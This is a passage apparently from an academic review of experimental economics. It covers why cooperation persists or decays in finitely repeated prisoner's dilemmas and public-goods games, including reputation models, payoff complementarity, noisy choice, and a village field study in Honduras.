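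The backward argument fails here because the player no longer knows that the partner will defect in every later round regardless of what happens now. This is true even if the player is completely selfish and reasons correctly back from the last round.

### A selfish partner who imitates tit-for-tat

The example assumes that a partner who doesn't follow tit-for-tat always defects, but a selfish partner can do better by copying tit-for-tat to keep the player cooperating, then defecting later. In the full model of Kreps and colleagues, the partner either follows tit-for-tat or is selfish and plans ahead in this way.

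A selfish partner who departs from tit-for-tat reveals that they are selfish. Both players then know that they are both selfish, and by backward induction they defect for the rest of the game. The partner therefore has to weigh a one-time gain from defecting against the benefits of future cooperation, so imitating tit-for-tat is worth more when many rounds remain.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the chance of tit-for-tat, but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs above and a 10 per cent chance of tit-for-tat, their formula implies that a selfish partner always imitates tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. If the players also avoid any equilibrium that leaves both worse off than another would, they both cooperate in more than 900 rounds of a 1,000-round game.

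The proof doesn't guarantee any cooperation in the ten-round games that experimenters usually run. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so cooperation may last much closer to the end than the formula implies. But they also describe play near the end as complex, and a short game shows why the table's thresholds don't carry over.

Suppose the game has three rounds and *p* is one half. A selfish partner cooperates in round one so that the player will cooperate in round two, when the partner plans to defect. But if the partner is sure to cooperate in round one, the player does best to defect then, cooperate in round two so that the partner will resume cooperating if it plays tit-for-tat, and defect again in round three. This earns 8 points on average, compared with 7.5 for cooperating until the last round. In the simpler example, cooperating was better than defecting whenever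 *p* was above one fifth.

A player may cooperate even when she knows that her partner is selfish and not truly committed to tit-for-tat, if the partner isn't sure that she knows. The partner then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling her, and she pretends to be fooled because this gives her a higher payoff than exposing the act. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can last until near the end as long as the partner's selfishness is not common knowledge.

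In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly and concluded that it appeared to predict play well.

### Selfish players who know that others reciprocate

Groups can sustain early giving even when everyone knows who is selfish. In the model of Ambrus and Pathak, all players know how many of them are selfish and how the rest reciprocate. Each reciprocal player has a target contribution and dislikes giving more or less than that. The target rises with what the others have given in the past and are expected to give now. Selfish players care only about their total earnings, but they know that their contributions raise the reciprocal players' later targets.

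With a return of 0.4, a selfish player loses 0.6 on each token given, so they benefit from giving one only if it leads the others to give more than 1.5 extra tokens over the remaining rounds. Ambrus and Pathak analyze a case where each reciprocal player matches the average of all the others' contributions so far, including those they are about to make in the current round. For a ten-round game with one selfish player and three reciprocal ones, their formula gives the following results.

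| Round in which the selfish player gives an extra token | Extra tokens the other three give later | What those tokens return to the selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The return exceeds the cost of 0.6 only in the first three rounds, so the selfish player gives all 20 tokens in each of those rounds and nothing afterwards. The reciprocal players also give 20 at first, but their contributions fall from 18 tokens in round four to 13 in round ten because the selfish player's zeros lower the average.

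Giving falls in this example even though nobody learns anything or makes a mistake, and everyone foresees the fall from the start. Ambrus and Pathak proved that this pattern holds more generally, provided that reciprocity doesn't grow stronger over the game and reciprocal players never change their giving by more than one token in response to a one-token change in others' giving. Under these conditions, there is almost always a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, and contributions never rise in it. Reciprocal players also keep giving for at least as long as any selfish player does.

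The example with averages doesn't match real groups very well. In it, the group still gives almost 10 tokens per person in round ten, whereas experienced groups in Ambrus and Pathak's own experiment averaged 0 in one session and 2.3 in another. The result also depends heavily on how many players are selfish. Two selfish players would give only in round one, and with three, nobody would ever give anything.

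### Testing who stops first

To find out who was selfish, Ambrus and Pathak first had people play a gift-exchange game, in which one person sends tokens to another, who can send some back. In each of two sessions, they labelled the eight people who returned the most as reciprocal and the eight who returned the least as selfish. The selfish players had returned nothing, while the reciprocal players had returned about as much as they had received.

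These people played ten-round linear games in groups of four after seeing how the other members had behaved in the gift game. Eight groups had three reciprocal players and one selfish player, and eight had one reciprocal player and three selfish players.

| | Mostly reciprocal groups | Mostly selfish groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution of selfish players, out of 20 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Average contribution of reciprocal players | 10.7 | 5.0 |
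| Groups in which a reciprocal player gave last | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Selfish players gave more when grouped with reciprocal players, as the model predicts. But they gave 4.8 tokens even in groups with only one reciprocal player, where the example with averages predicts zero. Either that one player had more influence than the example allows, or some of the people who kept everything in the gift game were not consistently selfish.

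Reciprocal players made their last contribution in round 7.4 on average and selfish players in round 5.2. Ambrus and Pathak take this difference as support for their prediction. But three-quarters of the selfish players were in mostly selfish groups, where everyone gave less, so part of the gap may be due to the groups they were in. Comparing players within the same group avoids this problem but gives weaker evidence. The last person to give was a reciprocal player in all eight mostly reciprocal groups and in three of the eight mostly selfish ones, compared with about six and two if the last giver had been a random member.

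Ambrus and Pathak also tested whether players gained by contributing more early on. In newly formed groups, a player gave about 0.3 tokens more in round two for each additional token the others contributed on average in round one. In groups that had already played together, the increase was 0.7 tokens. If three partners respond at the higher rate, one extra token raises their combined contributions in the next round by 0.7 tokens, about half of what a selfish player needs to break even. The rest would have to come from later rounds, but they did not estimate those effects because players' later choices depend on one another. The higher figure may also partly reflect the groups' shared history.

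### Why giving jumps after a restart

When Andreoni unexpectedly announced ten more rounds, contributions in his fixed groups returned almost to their starting level. Ambrus and Pathak argue that this happened because selfish players could again influence what others gave later, which they cannot do in what players believe is the last round. Reciprocal players expect the selfish players to start giving again, so the reciprocal players give too. This explanation works whether players treat the new rounds as a separate game or as an extension of the old one.

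If contributions fell because people slowly learned that giving doesn't pay, experienced players should not start giving again in a new game. To test this, Ambrus and Pathak had people play six ten-round games. After each game, a group had a 25 per cent chance of staying together for the next one and otherwise split up. In one session, 16 experienced players whose groups stayed together all gave nothing in round ten, then averaged 10.9 tokens in the first round of the next game. In a session where players also forecast the others' contributions, the average rose from 5.6 to 10.1.

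The players knew the game might restart, which may have raised contributions in round ten and made the jump smaller than it would have been after a completely unexpected restart. Still, people who had been through several declines, and mostly predicted the next one, started contributing again. This is hard to explain by learning alone and fits a plan to cooperate early and stop later.

### Separating strategy from goodwill

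Strategic players stop cooperating at the end because there are no future rounds to benefit from, but genuine reciprocators may also stop because they expect their partner to defect. This usually makes it hard to tell whether a player's earlier cooperation was strategic. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2011) presents a way to distinguish the two motives.

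In one experiment, pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma in which one partner moved first and the other responded. After each round, the game had a 60 per cent chance of continuing. Both players chose what they would do if the current round was the last and if it wasn't. In each case, second movers chose one response to cooperation and one to defection. A second mover could therefore commit to rewarding a cooperator in the last round without guessing what the first mover would do.

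| What the second mover does | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Always defects | 44% |
| Rewards cooperation, except in the last round | 33% |
| Rewards cooperation in every round, including the last | 6% |
| Always cooperates | 5% |
| Anything else | 13% |

Second movers who rewarded cooperation only while more rounds remained accounted for 57 per cent of second movers' cooperative actions, compared with 14 per cent for those who rewarded it even in the last round. Among first movers, the most common cooperative plan was also to cooperate in every round but the last.

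Cooperation fell by 33 percentage points between earlier rounds and the last. Of this fall, 18.6 points came from first movers who stopped cooperating because, as far as Reuben and Suetens could infer, they expected their partners to defect. Another 13.6 points came from second movers who stopped for strategic reasons, and less than one point from second movers reacting to the first movers' defections. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, similarly found that people's beliefs about their partners' choices were generally accurate.

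Reuben and Suetens calculated that a selfish second mover would do better by building a reputation than by always defecting if more than 2.8 per cent of first movers were genuine reciprocators. This threshold depends on the chance of another round. They wanted cooperation to be unprofitable among players who all knew one another to be selfish, as in a game with a known end, which requires that chance to be below 61 per cent. They chose 60 per cent, so only a few reciprocators were needed to make building a reputation worthwhile. With a 50 per cent chance, the threshold would be 22 per cent. In practice, second movers earned almost exactly the same amount from building a reputation as from always defecting.

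### How slowly cooperation retreats

If players cooperate strategically and expect one another to stop near the end, each should want to stop one round before the other. As players gain experience, cooperation should therefore break down earlier and earlier, moving towards the first round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) found in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that this happens, but very slowly.

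Researchers reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 people and ran a new one in which people played 20 or 30 games, each with a random partner. Over time, players in every experiment increasingly used a threshold strategy, cooperating up to a certain round unless their partner defected first, and defecting from then on. The most profitable reply to someone who plans to defect from round six is to defect from round five, so once players use such strategies, defection tends to start earlier.

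In the version of the new experiment most favourable to cooperation, which had eight rounds per game, cooperation held up for six rounds in the first five games and for four or five rounds in the last five. But by then cooperation in round one had risen to almost 90 per cent and showed no sign of falling. Embrey and colleagues also simulated longer play using a model of how each person had learned, and found that cooperation kept declining but could remain substantial even after much more experience.

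These opposite movements help explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether people learn to reason backward. At first, many people defect and then return to cooperating, so the first defection often comes early. As they settle on threshold strategies, they stop doing this, and the first defection comes later on average, as Andreoni and Miller observed, but the last round with any cooperation comes earlier. Researchers could therefore see people moving toward or away from backward reasoning, depending on which round they measured.

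How much people cooperate at the start depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds. Take the extra earnings from mutual cooperation over mutual defection as one unit. Let *g* be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, *ℓ* the loss from cooperating against a defector, and *H* the number of rounds. Embrey and colleagues then calculate how likely a partner must be to cooperate for a player to break even by cooperating:

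*ℓ* ÷ (*H* − 1 + *ℓ* − *g*).

This measure compares always defecting with cooperating in every round, including the last, until the partner defects. In the ten-round example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its value is about 1/17, close to the 1/19 for a player who plans to defect at the end. A lower value means better prospects for cooperation.

| Payoffs | Rounds | *g* | *ℓ* | Chance of a cooperative partner needed | Cooperation in round one |
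|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Falls with experience |
| Difficult | 8 | 2.5 | 2.83 | 0.39 | Mostly 40–60%, no trend |
| Easy | 4 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.41 | Mostly 40–60%, no trend |
| Easy | 8 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.19 | Rises to almost 90% |

Extra rounds seem to encourage cooperation mainly by giving players more to gain from it. A common explanation is that people find it harder to reason back through more rounds, but the middle rows of the table are evidence against this. One game has twice as many rounds as the other, yet the required chance is almost the same in both, and so is cooperation in round one.

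### Known and random endings

A known end should matter most when players are close to it. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) compared three versions of a linear public-goods game, with 60 students in each. Students played in fixed groups of four and received five tokens each per round, with a return of 0.5 on contributions. One version ended after six announced rounds, one after eleven, and one when a die roll came up one, which takes six rounds on average.

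| Round | Six rounds announced | Eleven rounds announced | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 2.42 | 2.45 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 |
| 8 | – | 1.65 | 2.35 |
| 10 | – | 1.05 | 2.69 |
| 11 | – | 0.48 | 2.67 |

The clearest comparison is in round six, when all the players had five rounds of experience. Those in their last round gave about half as much as those who expected five more rounds, so the approaching end explains the sharp fall better than the number of rounds already played.

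In the games with a random end, the figures for later rounds come from few groups, because only five of the 15 reached round six and only three reached round 11. A die roll determined which groups continued, and these groups had not been more generous in the early rounds, so it is unlikely that only generous groups were left.

Over all rounds, groups gave 2.72 tokens with a random end and 2.07 with a known one. Anderson and colleagues note that two earlier comparisons, by Tan and Wei (2014) and by Lugovskyy and colleagues (2017), found no reliable overall difference, though both found some evidence that players gave more in late rounds when the end was random. In all three studies, players started at similar levels whether or not they knew when the game would end.

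We would expect this if selfish players build a reputation while the end is far off. But groups whose game had a random end gave only about half of their tokens, even though selfish players could have sustained full contribution by threatening to stop contributing if anyone held back. The prospect of future rounds seems to prevent the late fall in contributions without bringing groups close to full cooperation.

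### What payoff complementarity changes

The theories and experiments described so far in this section concern the prisoner's dilemma or the linear public-goods game. Some of their consequences for games with payoff complementarity follow from simple calculations, but others are still conjecture.

Embrey and colleagues note that a linear game between two players who give everything or nothing is a prisoner's dilemma in which *g*, the temptation to defect, equals *ℓ*, the loss from cooperating alone. Contributions become complements when *ℓ* is larger than *g*, because a player then loses less by giving if the partner gives too. If *g* and *ℓ* are both 1 in a four-round game, a player needs a 33 per cent chance of a cooperative partner. Lowering *g* to 0.2 reduces this to 26 per cent, but raising *ℓ* to 1.8 increases it to 47 per cent. Both changes make contributions complements to the same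 degree. Complementarity therefore encourages early cooperation if it reduces the temptation to defect, and discourages it if it increases the loss from cooperating alone. The easy and difficult payoffs in Embrey and colleagues' experiment had almost the same gap between *ℓ* and *g*, so the experiment does not test this.

Stronger complementarity gives the single round a second equilibrium, so cooperation can last through the final round. In the earlier game with None and Middle, choosing Middle in a single round was worthwhile only if the partner was more likely than not to choose it too. Repeating the game lowers this threshold if the partner either always chooses None or starts with Middle and then copies the player. Starting with Middle, and switching to None if the partner chooses None, is then worthwhile if the chance of a copying partner is above 1 in 4 with two rounds, or above 1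 in 20 with ten.

This makes high contributions easier to reach but does not guarantee them. Kreps and colleagues found a similar limit in another version of their model, where each player thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation. If both do enjoy it, a single round has two equilibria, as it would under strong complementarity. The players may then cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may also defect throughout. If one player is known to be selfish, only defection is possible. By contrast, a small chance that one player plays tit-for-tat makes cooperation unavoidable in a long enough game.

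Even a tiny complementarity in preferences can have large effects when it creates a second equilibrium. In Klumpp (2010), *Finitely Repeated Voluntary Provision of a Public Good*, players get a little satisfaction from giving, which grows as the others give more. A single round then has two equilibria, one in which everyone gives nothing and one in which everyone gives a very small amount. The threat of losing that small amount in the last round supports a slightly larger contribution in the round before, which supports a larger one in the round before that, and so on. In a 15-round example with four players and a return of 0.5, players can give everything for roughly the first half, but they give almost nothing in the last few rounds.

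Klumpp analysed only the linear payoff rule, but payoff complementarity should make such motives more effective. In Fenig and colleagues' game at ρ = 0.65, giving the last token reduces a player's payoff by 0.16 when everyone gives 20, compared with 0.6 in the linear game. If matching others' full contributions gave people satisfaction worth just over 0.16 per token, everyone giving everything would be an equilibrium of a single round. In the linear game, that satisfaction would have to be worth more than 0.6 per token. It is conjecture that people have preferences of about this strength, and that these preferences explain the high giving at ρ = 0.65.

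Ambrus and Pathak state that their results extend to many games beyond the linear one, but they don't prove it. Their proof assumes that the last round has only one equilibrium, which is not the case when complementarity is strong. Weaker complementarity, as at ρ = 0.65, should make the final drop in contributions smaller, because selfish players would still give something in the last round if they expected reciprocal players to give. Nobody has yet shown how this would change the earlier rounds, when selfish players are also trying to influence what others give later.

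### Giving that reputation cannot explain

A selfish player who cooperates to protect a reputation has no reason to do so in the last round. Where giving is unprofitable in a single round, a concern for reputation can therefore explain an end-game effect, such as the sharp final fall among Potters and Suetens's cooperating pairs, but not why some people still give in a round they know to be the last. In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, second movers chose to reward a cooperative first mover in the last round about 21 per cent of the time, although they had nothing more to gain from that partner.

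Regrouping creates a similar difficulty. In Ambrus and Pathak's model, nobody gives anything in a one-round game if everyone knows that at least one group member is selfish. In Klumpp's model with a small satisfaction from giving, players who change groups also give only the tiny amount they would give in a one-round game. Klumpp shows that they could sustain larger contributions if they settled for slightly less than the highest possible earnings, because a refusal to give can spread from group to group, but they would have to expect this distant and indirect punishment.

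Reputation therefore does little to explain why Andreoni's regrouped players gave as much as they did, or why players at ρ = 0.65 in Fenig and colleagues' experiment kept giving.

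## Why contributions sometimes do not fall in the last round

A player who gives only to keep others giving should stop in the last round. *Cooperation and Strategic Complementarity* (Lappalainen, 2018) reports an experiment in which contributions did not drop at the end, although they were far above the only equilibrium of the single-round game.

The 80 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Turku in Finland, had 10 tokens each per round and played 20 rounds in groups of five. Half of them played a game of complements and half a linear control. In both games, each further token that a player kept was worth less than the one before. The first earned 18 points, the second 16, and so on down to the tenth, which earned nothing. The games differed only in what each player received from the fund:

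- Complements: 3/8 × own contribution × (the sum of the other four contributions)
- Linear control: 3 × (the sum of all five contributions)

In the complements game, contributions multiply one another. An extra token earns the player who gives it 15 points if the other four give everything, 3 points if they give 2 tokens each, and nothing if they give nothing. In the linear control, an extra token always earns 3 points. Unlike with most public goods, a player who gives nothing in the complements game gets nothing from the fund, however much the others give.

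Lappalainen set the payoffs so that in both games the only equilibrium is for each player to give 2 tokens, and each player earns 150 points if everyone gives all 10. A computer formed new groups each round from the 20 people in a session.

Contributions averaged 6.43 tokens under complements and 3.26 in the linear control. They did not decline over the rounds in either game, and neither game showed an end-game effect. Complementarity therefore cannot be the whole reason contributions did not drop. But players in the linear control contributed only 1.26 tokens more than the equilibrium amount, so their contributions had little room to fall. It is harder to explain why contributions under complements stayed more than 4 tokens above equilibrium.

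### The gain from leaving full contribution

If the other four players give everything, a selfish player in the game with complements earns the most by giving 8 tokens, which yields 154 points instead of the 150 from giving everything. In the linear control, the best contribution is 2 tokens, which raises earnings from 150 points to 214. At 15 points to the euro, the gain from giving less is about 27 cents with complements and €4.27 in the linear control. Only one of the 20 rounds, picked by a die roll, counted for pay, so the gain with complements was worth little more than a cent on average.

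In both games, a player who misses the best response by *d* tokens loses *d*² points, or 1 point for one token, 4 points for two and 64 points for eight. A player gains little by leaving full contribution under complements because the best response itself has risen to 8 tokens, not because mistakes lose fewer points. Lappalainen's comparison is cleaner in this respect than that of Fenig and colleagues, because in their game stronger complementarity also reduced the loss from giving too much.

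| The other four each give | Best response, complements | Points lost by giving 10 instead | Best response, linear control | Points lost by giving 10 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 90 | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 2 | 64 | 2 | 64 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 33 | 2 | 64 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 64 |

Under complements, a player who contributes everything loses little only if the others also give a lot, and loses more than in the linear control if they give nothing. Lappalainen measured attitudes to risk with a series of lottery choices and found that they did not reliably predict contributions, although cautious people might be expected to give less because of this larger possible loss.

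### How slowly best responses fall

If the others give an average of *m* tokens, the best response under complements is 0.5 + 0.75*m*. Suppose all five players start at 10 tokens and then give the best response to the previous round. They give 8 tokens in round two, then 6.5, 5.4, 4.5 and 3.9. They still give 2.6 in round ten and get very close to 2 only near the end of the game. In the linear control, the same players would drop from 10 tokens to 2 in one round.

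The steep best response also limits how far contributions can drop in the last round. A selfish player who expects the others to give 6.43 tokens does best to give 5.3. So if everyone had turned selfish in round 20 but expected the others to keep giving 6.43, contributions would have fallen by only 1.1 tokens, whereas in the linear game of Fehr and Gächter they would have fallen to zero.

However, slow adjustment is not enough to explain the results. Players who began at 10 tokens and followed their best responses would average 3.6 tokens over the 20 rounds, far below the observed 6.43. Players who began at 8.9 tokens and moved only a fifth of the way towards the best response each round would average 6.43, but their contributions would fall to 4.6 by round 20. Lappalainen's players showed no such decline, so something must have kept their contributions above the best response throughout.

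### How mild generosity adds up

Modest generosity was enough to produce these results. Under complements, players gave an average of 6.43 tokens, about 1.1 more than the best response of 5.3. In the linear control, they gave 1.26 more than the best response, so by this measure complementarity did not make people more generous.

Complementarity made the same generosity raise contributions more. If everyone gives one token more than their best response, everyone's best response rises by 0.75 tokens, then by another 0.56, and so on, until contributions have risen by 4 tokens. An excess of 1.1 tokens therefore raises contributions from 2 tokens to about 6.4. A player who gives 1.1 tokens too much loses only 1.2 points, or about 8 cents if that round counts for pay.

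A single committed cooperator could have a similar effect. If one player always gives 10 tokens and the other four give their best response, those four each settle at 5.4 tokens and the group averages 6.3. In the linear control, the other four would each give 2 tokens and the group would average 3.6. Both averages are close to what Lappalainen observed.

In such a group, the four selfish players have no reason to cut their contributions in the last round, because they are already giving the amount that earns them the most in that round alone. Contributions can then hold steady to the end, as long as the cooperator remains willing to pay for them.

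Economists often describe generosity as the weight a person puts on other people's earnings. Someone with a weight of 0.2 would give up 20 cents to raise another person's earnings by a euro. If all five players had the same weight and made no mistakes, they would settle at the following contributions.

| Weight on each other player's earnings | Complements | Linear control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
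| 0.10 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

If players weighted each other player's payoff about 0.27 times as much as their own, everyone would contribute everything under complements. In the linear control, full contribution would take a weight of 1.33, so players would have to care more about each of the others than about themselves.

A weight of 0.21 reproduces the average contribution of 3.26 tokens in the linear control, and a weight of 0.23 reproduces the average of 6.43 under complements. The similarity of the two weights is less impressive than it looks, because the prediction under complements is very sensitive to the weight. A weight of 0.21 predicts only 5.4 tokens there.

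Both weights are also about twice as high as the one that Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) estimated in *Private costs and public benefits*. They asked 32 students how many of 25 tokens they would contribute in each of ten one-round linear games, without telling them what anyone else had done. Across the games, they separately varied what a token returned to its contributor and what it returned to each of the others. In groups of four where each of the others received 2 cents per token, lowering the contributor's net cost from 3 cents to 1 cent raised the average contribution from 4.9 tokens to 10.7. Raising what each of the others received from 2 cents to 6, with the cost still at 1 cent, raised the average to 14.3.

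People respond to the cost of giving as well as to how much it helps others. Goeree, Holt and Laury estimated that people put an average weight of 0.10 on others' earnings, with individual weights ranging from about −0.5 to almost 0.5. Their model also allowed for imprecise choices, which could explain some of the apparently generous giving in Lappalainen's games.

### Imprecise choices

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, is a formal model of imprecise choice. In this model, people are more likely to make better choices but are not certain to make the best one. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018) that mistakes that lower a player's payoff a little are more likely than those that lower it a lot, and that players allow for others' mistakes when predicting what they will do.

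In the most common version, the probability of a choice is proportional to

e^(expected earnings ÷ μ),

where μ (the Greek letter mu) measures the amount of noise. As μ approaches zero, players almost always make the most profitable choice. When μ is very large, they choose almost at random. In both of Lappalainen's games, where missing the best response by *d* tokens costs *d*² points, this produces a bell curve centred on the best response and cut off at 0 and 10 tokens.

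Mistakes do not cancel out on such a scale, because a player whose best response is 2 tokens can give at most 2 too few but as many as 8 too many. In *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) showed that in games like the linear control, noise puts the average contribution between the equilibrium and half the endowment. They cite an experiment by Claudia Keser with an equilibrium of 7 tokens out of 20, in which players averaged 8.9 in the last five rounds. Lappalainen's average of 3.26 tokens also fits the model's prediction, since it lies between 2 and 5.

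Response times provide some evidence that mistakes can look like generosity. In *Error Prone Inference from Response Time*, Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2016) compared games with different equilibrium contributions. People who decided quickly gave more than slower ones when the equilibrium was below the midpoint of the contribution scale, but less when it was above. If quick deciders were simply more generous, they should have given more in both cases.

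Regrouping may make such mistakes more common. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, Reputation, and Noise in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, found that regrouped players chose less consistently than players who kept the same partners. They suggest that this inconsistency is why Andreoni's regrouped players gave more than players in his fixed groups, since mistakes could only raise contributions in his game.

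Noise can also explain why contributions stay level. Anderson, Goeree and Holt describe players who keep adjusting towards higher earnings but make random errors. Such players end up at the quantal response equilibrium wherever they start. Their contributions fall over the rounds if they begin above the equilibrium level, rise if they begin below it, and stay roughly constant if they begin near it. This adjustment does not depend on how many rounds remain, so players do not treat the last round differently from earlier ones.

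But noise alone cannot explain contributions of 6.43 tokens under complements. With an average that high, the best response would be 5.3 tokens, slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so mistakes would pull contributions down. Noise can never raise the average above 5 tokens in this game. Enough noise to produce contributions of 3.26 tokens in the linear control would produce only about 4.1 under complements. If players also put a weight of 0.10 on others' earnings, with enough noise to fit the linear control, the predicted contribution is about 4.2, which accounts for half of the excess over the equilibrium. Explaining the rest would require stronger generosity or another motive, such as a wish to match what others give.

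Critics have objected that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey accept this for the most general form of the model, but point out that the versions researchers use assume the errors in different choices are independent and identically distributed. This assumption rules out many results, such as an average contribution above 5 tokens when players are not generous.

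In the experiment by Potters and Suetens, fixed pairs chose higher numbers when the best response was steep and the penalty for missing it was high than when the best response was flat and the penalty was low. This again contradicted the model, which predicts the opposite. The pairs may have hoped to gain from later cooperation with the same partner, which a model of a single round leaves out. Lappalainen's players were regrouped and had little reason for such hopes, but their contributions were still much higher under complementarity. This suggests that a steep best response can matter even without lasting partnerships, a question that Potters and Suetens had left open.

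### The same game in pairs

After the 20 rounds in groups of five, the same people played another 20 rounds in pairs, with a new random partner each round. The formula for the complements game stayed the same, but each player now had only one partner whose tokens could raise the return on their own. The best response became 0.5 + 0.19 × the partner's contribution, and the equilibrium fell from 2 tokens to 0.62.

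With such a flat best response, cooperation should disappear quickly. Two players who start at 10 tokens and follow their best responses give 2.4 tokens in the next round, then 0.9, then 0.7. If each gives one token more than the best response, contributions settle only 1.2 tokens above the equilibrium, compared with 4 tokens in groups of five.

Contributions quickly approached the equilibrium and averaged 1.19 tokens over the 20 rounds. In the linear control, Lappalainen adjusted the payoffs to keep the equilibrium at 2 tokens. Average contributions there fell only from 3.26 to 2.86.

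This contrast is harder to interpret because pairs in the complements game also had almost nothing to gain from cooperating. They earned 90.38 points each at the equilibrium and could earn at most 90.40, by giving 0.8 tokens each. If both gave everything, they earned only 37.5 each. In groups of five, full cooperation raised earnings from 94 points to 150. The fall to 1.19 tokens is consistent with the idea that a steep best response had been sustaining contributions, but people who simply gave whenever it helped the group would also have given less.

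The stakes near the equilibrium were also tiny. If the partner gave one token, a player who gave one token instead of none gained about 2 cents. Players chose exactly one token 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because it was a round number. A player who gave 5 tokens when the partner was at the equilibrium lost about €1.28, so players had a good reason to avoid giving a lot but hardly any reason to work out the exact best response.

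### How firm the result is

All participants played in groups of five before they played in pairs, so experience or boredom may have caused part of the fall in contributions from groups to pairs. Players in the linear control played in the same order and reduced their contributions by only 0.4 tokens, so the order probably explains little of the 5-token fall under complements.

The small number of sessions is a more serious problem. Lappalainen ran two sessions of 20 people for each game. People played in groups of five, and each person met every other person in the session about four times, so each session is closer to one observation than to 20. The same is true of the experiment by Fenig and colleagues, where contributions in two sessions with identical rules differed by 37 per cent of the endowment. That is more than the 32 per cent difference between Lappalainen's two games. Other experiments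 also find that complementarity raises contributions, but two sessions per game are too few to show by how much.

When participants played round 20, the last round of the five-player game, they knew that two more parts of the session would follow, although they did not yet have the instructions for them. Some may therefore have treated the round less as an ending than they would have if they had been about to leave.

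Lappalainen finds it "somewhat puzzling" that contributions showed neither a decline nor an end-game effect, and considers whether regrouping or feedback might be responsible. Regrouping leaves players little reputation to protect, which could explain the missing end-game effect, but the contributions of Andreoni's regrouped players still decayed. The feedback showed players what each member of their group had given but not what the others had earned, so they had to work out for themselves whether those who gave less had earned more. Earlier findings conflict on how regrouping and feedback each affect contributions. A steep best response helps to explain the steady contributions in the complements game, but contributions also held steady in the linear control, where the best response was 2 tokens whatever the others gave.

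## How a group's first rounds shape its later contributions

If people give more when their partners give more, a group's first few rounds could decide how it plays for the rest of the game. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu looked for this effect among 2,591 people in 134 villages in western Honduras. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, published in December 2025, they conclude that contributions split early into a low path and a high path, which rarely converge. Differences between players did last, but much of the evidence fits the simpler explanation that some people are consistently more generous than others.

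### The game in the villages

Players made their choices on tablets and could not tell who was in their group. They stayed in the same group of five for ten rounds. In each round, a player received 12 lempiras and decided how much to put into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the five. A player therefore earned

12 − own contribution + 0.4 × (the sum of all five contributions).

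Each player earns 24 lempiras if everyone gives everything, and 12 if nobody gives. As in Fehr and Gächter's game, each unit given costs the giver a net 0.6 whatever the others give, so the payoffs contain no complementarity. Papamichalis and colleagues infer the strategic complementarities they write about from how people behaved.

Although players did not know when the game would end, average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras in round one to about 6 in round ten. Only 9 per cent of players gave nothing in round ten, compared with 73 per cent in the final rounds of the experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite.

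The hidden ending probably explains only part of this difference. Anderson and colleagues found higher contributions when the end was random, but González, Güth and Levati (2005), in *When does the game end?*, found no significant change in average contributions when players did not all know exactly when the game would end. The villagers also played for more money than students usually do, taking home between 98 and 290 lempiras in a region where people typically earn about 50 a day. But earlier experiments found that higher stakes alone do not raise contributions.

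### How the study found two paths

The simplest evidence comes from comparing the first and last rounds. A contribution counts as "high" if it is 6 lempiras or more, which is at least half of what a player had.

| | High in round ten | Low in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| High in round one | 1,055 players | 472 players |
| Low in round one | 195 players | 869 players |

Over the whole game, about 31 per cent of the players who started high ended low, and 18 per cent of those who started low ended high. From one round to the next, though, the rates were almost equal, with high players falling 19.5 per cent of the time and low players rising 18.5 per cent of the time. About 43 per cent of all players moved back and forth, crossing the line between high and low at least twice.

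Papamichalis and colleagues tried to filter out this movement with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each player is in one of two unobserved states and that contributions vary around an average for each state. They estimated averages of 4.1 lempiras in the low state and 9.1 in the high state. Players had a 99.1 per cent chance of staying low from one round to the next and a 97.4 per cent chance of staying high. But in another version of the model, in the appendix, these chances are 76 and 84 per cent, which would mean that players rise more easily than they fall. Estimates of how long players stay in each state, and of which way they move more easily, therefore depend on how the model is fitted.

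The researchers also sorted players with similar ten-round histories into clusters. They scored how well each set of clusters separated the players, with 1 meaning clean separation and 0 heavy overlap. Two clusters scored 0.36, and three to six clusters scored lower. However, this score cannot be used to assess a single cluster, so it cannot show whether players really split into groups or ranged continuously from stingy to generous. A third of the 1,826 players in the high cluster gave less than 6 lempiras in the last round.

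The researchers checked whether the low cluster was an accident of the sample by repeatedly drawing new samples of villages and sorting the players again. The low cluster usually contained between about 30 and 65 per cent of the players. But the researchers had set the method to find two clusters every time, so the check provides little evidence about whether two is the right number.

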